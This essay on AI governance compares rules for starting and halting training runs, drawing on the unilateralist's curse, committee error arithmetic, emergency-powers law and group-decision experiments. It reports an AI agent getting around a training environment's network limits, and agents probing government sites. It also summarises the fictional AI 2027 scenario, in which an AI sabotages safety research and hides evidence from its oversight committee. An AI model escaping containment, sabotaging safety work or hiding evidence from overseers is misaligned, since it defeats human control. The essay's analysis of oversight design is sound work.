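Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a government project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to take over the development of superintelligence within a few years. He thought a technology comparable to weapons of mass destruction needed a sane chain of command and should not depend on the head of a start-up. The same year, a commission advising Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

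The Manhattan Project had a clear chain of command, but voters could not judge decisions they had never heard of. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and that even they learned little about it. Vice President Harry Truman found out only after Franklin Roosevelt died. Bostrom also shares Amodei's fear that automated force could help someone seize power. He doubts that even democratic control would make such a project representative, since about 96 percent of people live outside the United States.

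Since 2024, the United States has moved towards blocking private companies' releases rather than taking the companies over. Bostrom favours a similar approach. He would keep development in companies with shareholders around the world, let the government ban unsafe products, and make it as hard as possible for any government to seize the companies.

### Checks inside a central project

A single project could still have strong internal checks. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development, but describes the safeguards a centralised project would need. She proposes that Congress set up by law a civilian board of technical experts to make several of the project's decisions.

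| Decision | Who could take it |
|---|---|
| Halt a training run immediately | Any member of the technical staff, or the president |
| Extend the halt | Increasingly senior staff, and finally the board |
| Resume training after a pause | The board, by a supermajority |
| Begin pre-training or the next stage of training, use a model internally, or give it more access | The board, by a supermajority |
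| Change reporting rules or approve new tests | The board, by a simple majority |
| Negotiate with a rival country after a pause | Government policymakers outside the board |

The rule about halting was inspired by Toyota, where any worker on a production line can pull a cord to stop it. In the AGI project, a worried engineer would contact a designated colleague, who would have to carry out the halt. That colleague would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the halt within an hour, and a credible threat would be reported to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse this power, which is why longer pauses would need senior approval.

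Before each new stage, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe. If they could not, the project would stop there. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary.

She suggests choosing the board the same way as the five-member body that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates its members, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats. She does not specify the size of the supermajority. If it were four of five, any two members could block a training run, and one party's members could never approve one alone. This protection would be much weaker if the president could dismiss members who voted no.

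Other safeguards are meant to keep the board informed. One team would audit the project's safety work, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take their case to a panel through a representative, anonymously if they wished. Hastings-Woodhouse models this process on the US nuclear regulator, where such disputes go to a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command.

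Under this plan, a single organisation builds AGI, but no one person can approve its riskiest steps. The president can halt a run alone but needs others' approval to restart it. So the plan keeps the chain of command that Aschenbrenner wanted for running the project, but requires shared control over whether to go ahead.

### A decider who gains from winning

The case for one decision-maker depends on that person being well informed, having the right incentives and being removable. If that person gains from winning a race, their incentives are wrong and the other two conditions become weaker.

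Owners who fear that AI will kill them can still have an incentive to keep building it. Suppose an owner thinks their own project has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, but expects that if they stop, a rival will finish first with a project that has a 12 percent chance of doing so. By stopping, the owner would lose the prize and slightly raise their own risk of dying. Both owners might prefer that both stop and the risk fall to 1 percent, but neither can achieve this alone. Mowshowitz sees similar reasoning in Anthropic's filing. In his account, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, and it will not slow the frontier on its own. Anthropic did postpone a training run the month after the filing, so competition does not rule out every delay.

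Wanting to win makes people less well informed, because they have a reason to discount bad news and their staff have a reason not to report it. Hastings-Woodhouse expects organisational incentives to favour whoever assesses a risk less cautiously.

The votes that let founders refuse a profitable release also prevent shareholders from removing them after a reckless one. Hamilton defended a single executive on the assumption that the public could replace the president. He thought a council made sense for the English king, because nobody could hold the king to account and his advisers could at least answer for their advice. A founder with a permanent voting majority is closer to the king. Formal power to dismiss a leader may not be enough either. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from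 investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Defenders can reply that sharing control does not fix bad incentives if every director profits from winning too. They can also argue that making the founder easier to remove could make the company less safe, because shareholders who want faster growth might replace a cautious founder with a reckless one. This is a good argument against giving investors the power to remove the founder, but an independent body with no money at stake could hold that power instead.

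Another reply is to end the race by putting all development into one project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers it a key advantage that the project's leaders could set one standard for pausing without fearing that a less careful American company would overtake them. But they could still fear that China would, and she warns that they might accept some risk of catastrophe for that reason.

Defenders may add that a single leader can make a deal with a rival and carry it out, while a coalition's negotiators must keep seeking their factions' approval. But that leader could also break a promise to pause without anyone else's consent, so the rival would need some way to check compliance. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a government laboratory to start developing ways to verify such agreements alongside the AGI project.

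## The case for different rules to start and to stop

Supporters of the mixed position want many people to agree before a risky step, but would let one person or a few order a stop. In the plan by Hastings-Woodhouse, for example, any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, but restarting it takes a supermajority of the board. Stock exchanges go further and halt trading automatically when prices reach a level fixed in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the exchanges wrote this rule in calm times, so that nobody has to decide in a panic.

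One argument for this position is that a mistaken release may be permanent, while a mistaken halt may waste only a week. Another comes from arithmetic about who ends up deciding when several people hold the same power.

### The most optimistic of five

Suppose five companies could each publish the weights of a powerful model, and all five want only what is best for the world. The true value of publishing is −10 on some scale, and the companies estimate it at −25, −15, −10, −5 and +5. Their average estimate is right, and four of the five keep their weights private, but the fifth publishes and everyone suffers the harm.

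Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several people can act alone, the person with the highest estimate of the action's value decides, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. The winner of an auction often overpays for the same reason. This can happen even if nobody is selfish and the estimates are unbiased on average. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, who expected them to do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

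Bostrom and his co-authors model each person's estimate as the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1. If a project's true value is −1, a person will wrongly think it beneficial whenever their error exceeds +1, which has a probability *p* of about 0.16. The chance that at least one of *N* people makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is 16 percent for one person, about 50 percent for four and 82 percent for ten.

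The table shows how five people would do under different decision rules, given the same assumptions. The harmful project has a true value of −1 and the beneficial one +1.

| Agreement needed to go ahead | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead | Chance that the beneficial project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 3 of 5 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 18% |
| All 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

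One person deciding alone would make each mistake 16 percent of the time. The unilateralist's curse is therefore an argument against letting any member of a group act alone, but not against giving one person control. Bostrom and colleagues note that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action. A majority vote does better still if people's errors are independent.

A majority is also the best of these rules if the two kinds of project are equally common and the two mistakes equally harmful. Requiring four of five becomes better only when a mistaken approval is about five times as harmful as a mistaken refusal, and requiring all five only when it is about 150 times as harmful. Someone who thinks a release might kill everyone will accept a ratio of 150, while someone who expects a bad release to cause a few weeks of bad publicity may not accept five. To justify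 a stricter rule for go decisions, supporters therefore have to show that a wrong release does much more harm than a wrong refusal.

Who gets a vote also matters. People who thought a project was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those who can act leaves them out. The companies able to train frontier models have all chosen to build them, so even if these companies voted unanimously, the voters would all be relative optimists.

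People who understand the curse can partly correct for it without voting, by asking what they would believe if everyone else had decided not to act. In a version of the model where the true values also vary around zero, each person in a group of two should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and each person in a group of four only if it exceeds 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to informal discussions that treat the curse as a problem for any group whose members can act alone, however they reason. But the correction requires knowing roughly how many others could act, and Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that real people can do the calculation.

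A more serious objection comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that a general rule against acting alone might not have led to better outcomes in the past, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. Ellsberg's example is also a poor guide to releasing dangerous technology, because he was trying to expose a failing policy.

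### The most fearful of ten

The same logic applies to stopping. If ten people can each halt a training run whose true value is +1, there is an 82 percent chance that at least one of them wrongly thinks it harmful, and the most fearful person then decides. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the same problem with "merely the sign reversed", and give the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. The problem would also affect the kill switches in Forethought's plan if any one of nine governments could use them alone.

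Supporters of easy stopping reply that one person should be able to halt a run only briefly, and that extending the halt should require a larger group. Suppose any of the ten can halt a run for a day, but keeping it halted takes six votes. Under the same assumptions, the beneficial run still has an 82 percent chance of losing a day, but only a 0.2 percent chance of a longer stop. If the run's true value is −1 instead, someone will almost certainly halt it, and there is a 99 percent chance that at least six will vote to extend the halt. This rule would work much less well if all ten relied on the same test report.

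They also want restarting to be a deliberate decision in which someone addresses the concern that caused the halt. These two safeguards can conflict. Suppose a board of five needs four votes for any decision, and three members want to extend a halt while two want to resume. If halts lapse unless the board renews them, the run resumes against the wishes of the majority. If restarting requires the board's approval, the run stays halted, but it would also stay halted if three members wanted to resume. Under that rule, a project could end because one frightened engineer halted the run and two cautious board members blocked its restart.

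One compromise would let the first day's halt lapse automatically, since only one person has judged it necessary. If a majority confirmed the danger, the run would stay halted until a larger majority accepted the evidence that it was safe to resume.

### Always and never

American nuclear commanders faced a similar conflict during the Cold War. Their weapons always had to be ready, even after a surprise attack, but never open to accidental or unauthorized use. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma". His colleague Scott Sagan wrote that the military had been "asked to do the impossible", in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

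Safeguards against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons make authorised use less reliable, and vice versa. If a weapon needs a code from Washington, a rogue officer can't fire it, but neither can a loyal one after Washington has been destroyed. Presidents from Eisenhower to Ford therefore authorised as many as seven senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions, according to Feaver and Geers in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. Each of these commanders had to hold everything needed to issue a valid order, so the officers below could not have told an unauthorised order from a genuine one. Arceneaux, who studies nuclear command, argues that delegating this authority early in a crisis makes unintended nuclear use more likely.

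AI companies face the dilemma with both kinds of decision. An engineer working alone at night should always be able to halt a dangerous run, but an intruder or a saboteur should never be able to. Requiring a colleague to confirm the halt stops a lone saboteur, but it also stops the engineer if the colleague is asleep. Nobody should be able to release a model without approval, but an approved security fix should always go out promptly. Requiring more signatures makes an unauthorised release harder but delays urgent fixes.

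The mixed position favours "always" for stop decisions and "never" for go decisions. Companies would accept some false alarms and some lost releases. Nuclear planners could not split the problem this way, because launching was both the urgent action and the irreversible one. In AI, the urgent action is usually to halt and the irreversible one is to release. For example, on 20 September 2026 an AI agent got around the network limits of an OpenAI training environment and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). A board would struggle to assemble a supermajority that quickly, but it could easily do so before the next training run.

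### Emergency powers that get harder to renew

In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed a way for governments to act quickly after a terrorist attack without making the emergency permanent. They could detain terrorism suspects without the usual evidence, but this power would lapse unless the legislature kept renewing it, by a larger majority each time. Ackerman called this rule a "supermajoritarian escalator".

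| Stage of the emergency | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not in session | The executive alone |
| Next two or three months | A simple majority |
| Next two months | 60 percent |
| Two months after that | 70 percent |
| Every later renewal | 80 percent |

Ackerman expected this to change behaviour well before the last vote. A president who will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use the power sparingly, and legislators who have already voted for it twice can oppose it without looking weak. The need for votes also gives the president a reason to hide embarrassing facts. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. After a lapse, the majority needed for a new emergency would fall only gradually, so a government couldn't escape the schedule by letting one emergency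 expire and declaring another.

No country had adopted the full scheme when Ackerman wrote. South Africa had a two-step version, which required 60 percent for extensions after the first few months. The governing party held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 percent, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely by itself. Israel had been under an official state of emergency since its foundation, and its law let a simple majority renew the emergency for a year at a time without limit. Poland has the opposite problem, because an emergency there must end after one extension even if the danger continues. Ackerman thought this would tempt officials to break the law. A training pause with a fixed end date would have the same flaw.

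Applying the escalator to AI requires deciding whether the emergency is the pause or the dangerous training run. If it is the pause, the pause gets harder to keep, and eventually just over a fifth of the voters can end it. If it is the training run, permission to continue gets harder to keep, and the same minority can stop the run. Supporters of easy stopping need the second version for the riskiest runs. The escalator would also need different thresholds for a small board. On a five-member board, a simple majority is already 60 percent, and 70 and 80 percent both mean four votes. Ackerman would probably not mind changing the thresholds, since he wrote in The American Prospect that he had no stake in the details.

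### What a pause costs

The case for easy stopping assumes that a halt causes little loss and that people can reverse it. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 give some evidence on this. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports Altman saying that the August pause would not prevent a new model from coming out soon but would affect later releases. The company estimated that its added monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it watched. In September, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models while ChatGPT kept running for the public. It decided to abandon the run involved in the escape and start a new one, so part of that work was lost.

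These losses look bearable for a large company, but OpenAI chose both pauses itself. Commenters on *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform* suspected that OpenAI lost little from the August pause, because a model that keeps breaking out of its test environment learns little of use. If they are right, the pause is poor evidence of how much a company would lose if one worried engineer halted a run that was going well.

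Restarting was also less deliberate than the mixed position requires. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, OpenAI promised to resume after the September pause "only when we are confident" in its additional safeguards. The company itself decides whether it is confident, and the August report by 刘 noted that outsiders had no way to check whether it had met its own standard. Charbel-Raphael wants written conditions for lifting a pause. Without them, the company that gains from resuming can decide how much evidence is enough.

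### When a stop is also a start

Decisions to start and to stop are sometimes hard to tell apart. Withdrawing a model from hospitals stops its use, but it also starts a period in which doctors have to work without it. Halting the training of a safer successor keeps the older model in use. An executive who wants to avoid a vote might also describe a new training run as the continuation of an old one, or switching off a monitoring system as stopping a faulty program.

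A rule could refer to irreversible harm instead of "go" and "stop". Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest separate rules for chips that develop AI and chips that run existing systems. But somebody still has to classify each decision, and whoever does so effectively chooses how many people must agree.

The case for different rules is weakest when waiting is dangerous. Suppose a new model can find and repair security holes in hospital software. Releasing it this month carries a 2 percent chance of helping criminals cause a disaster, but holding it back carries a 5 percent chance that they cause the same disaster with another model before the holes are repaired. Blocking the release is then the riskier choice, yet if one refusal is enough to block it, whoever most underestimates the danger of delay makes the decision.

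Companies could approve some defensive releases in advance. Feaver and Geers consider advance authority easier to justify for defensive nuclear weapons, such as air-defence missiles, because the time to use them is very short and a mistake may do less harm. A board might agree beforehand that a small team can give a model to hospitals' security staff once an attack has begun. However, a model that finds security holes can help attackers as well as defenders, so it is harder to confine to defence than a missile. The board would also have to write the conditions before knowing what the attack would look like.

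A less careful rival creates a similar problem, since a company that pauses alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer. President Trump made a version of this argument in September 2026, when he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. But fear of a rival also rests on an estimate, which can be badly wrong. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building one and confided in colleagues, which triggered Britain's bomb project, according to Bostrom and his co-authors. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

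If any of several companies can decide that a rival's progress justifies skipping a pause, the one that most exaggerates the threat will skip it first. The length of the halt matters more here than the number of people who can call it. A day's halt would barely affect a race between companies, while a year's halt might decide it. A company can therefore let one engineer impose a day's halt, but it could safely accept a year's halt only if its rivals stopped too.

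## Do groups judge risk better than individuals?

Sharing control prevents mistakes only if the extra people notice dangers that one person would miss, which they often do. In laboratory experiments, groups have made better decisions than their members made alone, and elementary probability explains part of the improvement. But a group can do worse than one person if most of its members tend towards the wrong answer, and it does little better if they all rely on the same faulty evidence.

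### Three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers judge whether a model is safe to release. Each approves 20 percent of dangerous models and blocks 20 percent of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three approve a dangerous model is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, while the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 percent.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous model released | Safe model blocked |
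|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3 | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All 3 | 0.8% | 48.8% |

Majority rule roughly halves both error rates compared with a single reviewer. As in the earlier example of five people, the other two rules reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz analysed the general case, in which at least *k* of *n* reviewers must approve a project. If each reviewer approves a certain kind of project with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *j* of them approve it is C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. The chance that the committee approves is the sum of these chances for every *j* from *k* to *n*.

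The best rule again depends on the stakes. The harm ratio is the chance that a model is dangerous times the harm it would do, divided by the chance that it is safe times the good it would do. If one model in ten is dangerous, and a dangerous release does 100 times as much harm as a safe one does good, the ratio is about 11. Each reviewer is four times as likely to approve a safe model as a dangerous one, and four times as likely to refuse a dangerous model as a safe one, so each approval divides the ratio by four and each refusal multiplies it by four. A release is worthwhile on average if the ratio is below one after all the reviewers have voted. The best rule therefore requires the smallest number of approvals that brings the ratio below one, as Sah (1991) explains in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*.

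| Harm ratio before the review | Best rule for three reviewers |
|---|---|
| Below 1/64 | Release without a review |
| 1/64 to 1/4 | One approval |
| 1/4 to 4 | Two approvals |
| 4 to 64 | Three approvals |
| Above 64 | No release, even with three approvals |

A ratio of 11 therefore requires unanimity. If the harm from a dangerous release were 1,000 times the benefit of a safe one, the ratio would be 111, and even three approvals would not justify a release. The company would need more reviewers or better tests.

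With more reviewers, unanimity is often no longer the best rule. When the two kinds of error are equally likely, as they are here, the number of approvals required should rise by only one for every two members added. At a harm ratio of 11, a committee of five should require four approvals. It would release a dangerous model 0.7 percent of the time and block a safe one 26 percent of the time. Both rates are lower than for three reviewers who must all agree. But the two extra reviews add cost, and Sah and Stiglitz stress that this cost is why no real organisation can eliminate error by adding people.

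A company can also end up with the most permissive rule by accident. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), an earlier paper by the same two economists, compares two reviewers who must both approve a project with two who can each approve it alone. If each reviewer has a 20 percent error rate, a bad project would be accepted 4 percent of the time when both must approve it and 36 percent of the time when either can. A developer who took a model from one testing firm to another until one passed it would be using the second system. Sah notes that reviewers who can approve a project alone can partly correct for this by being stricter. The same is true of the unilateralist's curse.

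### When reviewers make the same mistake

These figures all assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that half the time the three reviewers rely on the same evidence and share one judgement, which is wrong 20 percent of the time. The other half of the time they judge independently. The chance that all three approve a dangerous model is then half of 20 percent plus half of 0.8 percent, which is 10.4 percent, or thirteen times the original figure. Adding reviewers would barely help, because even thirty would share a mistaken judgement and approve a dangerous model 10 percent of the time.

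Correlated error also makes agreement weaker evidence. Three approvals divide the harm ratio by 64 if the reviewers are independent, but by only about 6 if they share a judgement half the time. In the example with a ratio of 11, the company should therefore release the model in the first case but hold it back in the second.

Reviewers who read different reports can still share mistakes, perhaps because the same person appointed them. Sah notes that a manager who is bad at choosing people does more damage when he fills many posts, so an organisation that concentrates appointments will vary more in the quality of its managers. Likewise, a chief executive who can't recognise a good safety expert might choose a whole board of poor ones. Discussion can also spread mistakes. Sah warns that people who share their reasoning may contaminate one another's judgement, and his models mostly assume that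 members exchange little beyond a yes or no.

Unfamiliar projects make this worse, because reviewers have few past cases to check their opinions against, so their biases may matter more. Sah worried mainly that reviewers would reject good ideas. When photocopying became feasible, almost every major office equipment company failed to see a market for it. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's famous paper on pricing financial options before one of them accepted it. In AI, unfamiliarity could lead to the opposite mistake, because reviewers may dismiss a danger that no earlier model has posed.

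### The jury theorem and its reverse

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for large groups in 1785. If jurors vote independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of an odd-sized jury is more likely to be right than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 65 percent of the time in a jury of three, 73 percent in a jury of nine and about 98 percent in a jury of 101.

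When jurors are more likely to be wrong than right, the same calculation implies that larger groups do worse. Suppose a dangerous AI system ought to be switched off, but the evidence is unclear and each member of a committee has only a 40 percent chance of voting to do so. One member chosen at random would be right more often than a committee deciding by majority vote, which would make the right decision 35 percent of the time with three members, 27 percent with nine, and about 2 percent with 101.

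Changing the voting rule can solve this problem without shrinking the committee. According to Sah and Stiglitz, a very large committee of independent members makes almost no mistakes if the share of votes required for approval is higher than a member's chance of approving a bad project and lower than a member's chance of approving a good one. Members therefore don't need to be right more than half the time, as long as they are more likely to vote for a halt when the danger is real than when it is not, and the threshold for a halt lies between those two probabilities.

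### The committee in AI 2027

AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, has an outcome that depends on a vote of this kind. OpenBrain, an American company, uses a very capable system called Agent-4 to do most of its AI research. The company's staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. For example, Agent-4 does better on some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that read its internal activity also flag thoughts about deception and AI takeover. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

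In AI 2027, a joint committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the AI system Agent-4 inside the company. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. If two members switched their votes, the result would be the other ending, in which the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers then put the same questions to isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut the system down.

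If each of the ten members had a 40 percent chance of voting to slow down, six or more would do so only 17 percent of the time. The chance of a slowdown would also depend heavily on the default outcome. If the committee paused unless six members voted to continue, a 5–5 split would also stop Agent-4, and the chance of a slowdown would rise to 37 percent.

Requiring fewer votes to slow down would help even more. Suppose each member has a 40 percent chance of voting to slow down when Agent-4 is dangerous but only a 10 percent chance when it is harmless. If any three of the ten could order a slowdown, they would do so 83 percent of the time when Agent-4 is dangerous and 7 percent of the time when it is harmless. This supports the mixed position only if members can tell the two cases apart to some degree.

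A big group is also more useful for finding evidence than for voting on it. If each of ten researchers had an independent 20 percent chance of spotting the sabotage, at least one would spot it 89 percent of the time. But the ten might still vote to carry on if most of them found the evidence unconvincing.

The members of the fictional committee are far from independent, however. They hear the same briefings, and several of them run the company. Under the original majority rule, this makes a slowdown more likely. If the members shared one judgement half the time, the chance of a slowdown would rise from 17 to 28 percent, because the committee would behave more like a single member. But shared evidence becomes much more dangerous later in the story, when Agent-4's successor works out what would make the committee stop and ensures that the members never see it.

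### Students guessing about an urn

Experiments can test whether real groups do as well as this arithmetic suggests. After serving as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, where a committee sets interest rates, Alan Blinder thought that committees tended to be "inertial". *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) tested that belief on 100 students, mostly Princeton undergraduates, in 20 sessions of five.

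A computer simulated an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls. At a random point within the first ten draws, one colour rose to 70 percent of the balls. The students drew balls until they felt ready to guess which colour had become more common. They started each round with 40 points, gained 60 for a correct guess and lost one for each draw between the change and their guess. They also lost points for guessing before the change.

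Each student played 30 rounds alone and 60 in a group of five, in alternating blocks. In one block of group play, three members had to agree before the group could act, and in the other, all five had to agree.

Groups scored 86.8 points on average and individuals 83.7. Groups guessed the right colour 89.3 percent of the time, and individuals 84.3 percent. Groups waited for about as much evidence, guessing an average of 6.60 draws after the change, compared with 6.40 for individuals. Blinder and Morgan concluded that groups were no slower, but they did not measure clock time and were "quite certain" that groups took longer by that measure. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how quickly groups would act in an emergency at an AI company, where the delay that matters may be the minutes spent talking. Some of the groups' advantage came from the individuals' inexperience. When Blinder and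 Morgan excluded the first ten rounds of each type of play, the accuracy gap fell from 5 percentage points to 2.9.

Groups did better than individuals, but by much less than they would have if their members had made independent mistakes. Individuals guessed wrong 15.7 percent of the time, and groups of five guessed wrong 10.7 percent of the time. If the mistakes had been independent, a majority of the five would have been wrong only 3 percent of the time. The mistakes were probably correlated, since everyone in a group watched the same draws and an unlucky run of red balls could mislead all five.

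The decision rule made almost no difference. Groups were right 89.2 percent of the time under majority rule and 89.5 percent under unanimity. Once three or four students agreed, the others usually gave in at once, even when they could block the decision. If members of a safety board also drop their objections whenever they are outnumbered, requiring unanimity will protect the public no better than a majority vote.

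### Students running an economy

Blinder and Morgan ran a second experiment with another 20 groups of five, this time recruiting students who had taken a macroeconomics course. The students had to keep unemployment near 5 percent and inflation near 2 percent in a simulated economy by changing the interest rate. At a random time in the first ten quarters, a permanent change in demand pushed the economy away from these targets. Smaller random disturbances made this change hard to spot, and changes in the interest rate took effect only after a delay.

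The results were very similar to those from the urn experiment. Groups scored 88.3 and individuals 85.3. Groups initially moved the interest rate in the wrong direction 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 15.7 percent for individuals, and both took about the same number of quarters to react. Majority rule and unanimity again produced nearly identical scores. None of the average, median or best member's scores predicted the group's score well.

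The groups' scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points compared with 10.1 for individuals. For decisions about dangerous models, avoiding very bad results may matter more than raising the average by three points.

Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, three economists at the Bank of England, found a larger effect in a similar game (*Committees Versus Individuals*, 2005). They divided 170 students from the London School of Economics into 34 committees of five. Each student voted at a separate computer, and the median vote set the interest rate. Committees scored 68 on average, compared with 41 for individuals.

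Part of that gap reflects practice, because the individual average includes the first four rounds, when the students were still learning the game. When they played alone again in the last four rounds, they averaged 51. The committees still beat that average, but they did no better than their best member did in those rounds. However, a company choosing someone to make safety decisions can't know in advance who will be best.

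Committees also avoided nearly all the very low scores. Some individuals scored far below zero, while the only negative committee score in the published distribution was −1.8. The median vote explains much of this, since one student who wants a wildly wrong interest rate cannot move it far. But Lombardelli and colleagues found that outvoting bad players explained only part of the improvement, and attributed the rest to students learning from one another's votes.

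Committees that could discuss their decisions did no better than those that could only see one another's anonymous votes. They scored 67 and 69 respectively, a difference small enough to be chance. Earlier trials with the Bank's own staff had given a different result, so discussion may be more useful among people who know the subject. Still, an AI company could easily copy the version without discussion by asking reviewers to record their votes before they meet.

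### Bigger groups and appointed leaders

Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the interest-rate game with 252 students at Berkeley to test whether group size and leadership mattered. Some groups had four members and others had eight. In about half of the 42 sessions, the student who had scored highest when playing alone became the leader. The leader announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned twice as many points as the others.

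Groups again did better than individuals, scoring 86.6 points to 81.1. Groups of eight scored 2.3 points more than groups of four, but this fell to 1.3 after Blinder and Morgan adjusted for the members' ability, and the evidence for any difference was weak. Under the jury theorem, doubling a group of independent and fairly competent people should help more than this. But these students all watched the same economy, so the extra four had no new information.

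Having a leader made no measurable difference to a group's score. Groups with leaders scored 0.8 points lower, but chance could easily explain that gap, and it almost vanished after the adjustment for ability. The members' average skill predicted a group's score better than the leader's skill did.

The experiment did not test unitary control, because the leader could not overrule anyone and ties were rare. Blinder and Morgan add that a good score in a game is a poor measure of leadership, and that people may need longer than a 90-minute session to earn authority. They also excluded crises, where they thought leaders might matter more.

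### How far students resemble a safety board

The students in each group shared a scoring formula, so they wanted the same thing and nobody gained if the group made a mistake. On an AI company's board, one director may own shares that will rise after a release while another represents the public. The second director cannot correct the first one's judgement just by pointing out an error. Conflicting interests can also block decisions that a group with a common goal would settle quickly.

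The students also found out how well they were doing. In the urn experiment, they improved for about a dozen rounds and then levelled off. Directors who approve a dangerous model may not learn of the danger for months, and they may never learn that a model they blocked was safe. Lombardelli and colleagues found that the weakest players learned most during their game, but a director who judges AI risk poorly might not improve without feedback.

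The stakes in the laboratory were also low. A wrong guess about the urn cost each student 12 cents, and mistaking red for blue was no worse than mistaking blue for red. The experiments therefore can't show whether unanimity is worth its drawbacks when one mistake is irreversible and the other only delays a product. That depends on the harm ratio, which nobody knows for a frontier model.

Real groups may also make riskier choices than their members would alone. Lombardelli and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologist James Stoner, who called this a "risky shift". Members tend to produce more arguments for whatever most of them already favour, and then compete to support it. At a company that exists to build powerful AI, most decision-makers may start out in favour of the next training run.

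Irving Janis's study of American foreign policy, which Lombardelli and colleagues also describe, found a related danger in close-knit groups with a strong leader. Such groups could adopt plans that most members disagreed with, especially when short of time. An open exchange of views at the start of the meeting was the best protection. Similarly, in other experiments, the groups that did best on complex tasks were often those that disagreed most early in the discussion.

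## Do unchecked leaders make worse mistakes?

In Blinder and Morgan's simulated economy, groups did only slightly better than individuals on average, but their scores varied much less. Similarly, in research on governments and large companies, leaders with few checks on them do not reliably do worse on average, but their results are more extreme in both directions. War is the main exception, because rulers who answer to nobody seem to start more conflicts.

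### Why the spread matters

Suppose a committee gains 1 point from every model it releases. A single leader gains 3 points from nine releases in ten and loses 17 on the tenth, which also averages 1 point per release (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 17). If the company can recover from a bad release, both will average 10 points over ten releases, and a patient owner might not care which is in charge.

Now suppose a bad release ends everything, so no later release can make up for it. The leader has a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting through all ten releases and averages 6.5 points, compared with the committee's 10. Over fifty releases, the leader averages just under 10 points and the committee 50. Each of the leader's decisions is still as good on average as the committee's, but a mistake now loses 17 points plus all the gains that would have followed.

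A wide spread of outcomes can also be useful. An investor with shares in twenty start-ups may prefer bold founders, because one great success may pay for all the failures and the investor can lose only the money invested. But the harm a dangerous AI model does to the public can exceed what its shareholders put in.

### Fifty-seven deaths

Countries often change leaders for reasons connected with the economy, which makes it hard to tell how much the leader matters. Voters tend to keep presidents during booms, and coups are rarer when growth is high. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of those deaths does not depend on the economy.

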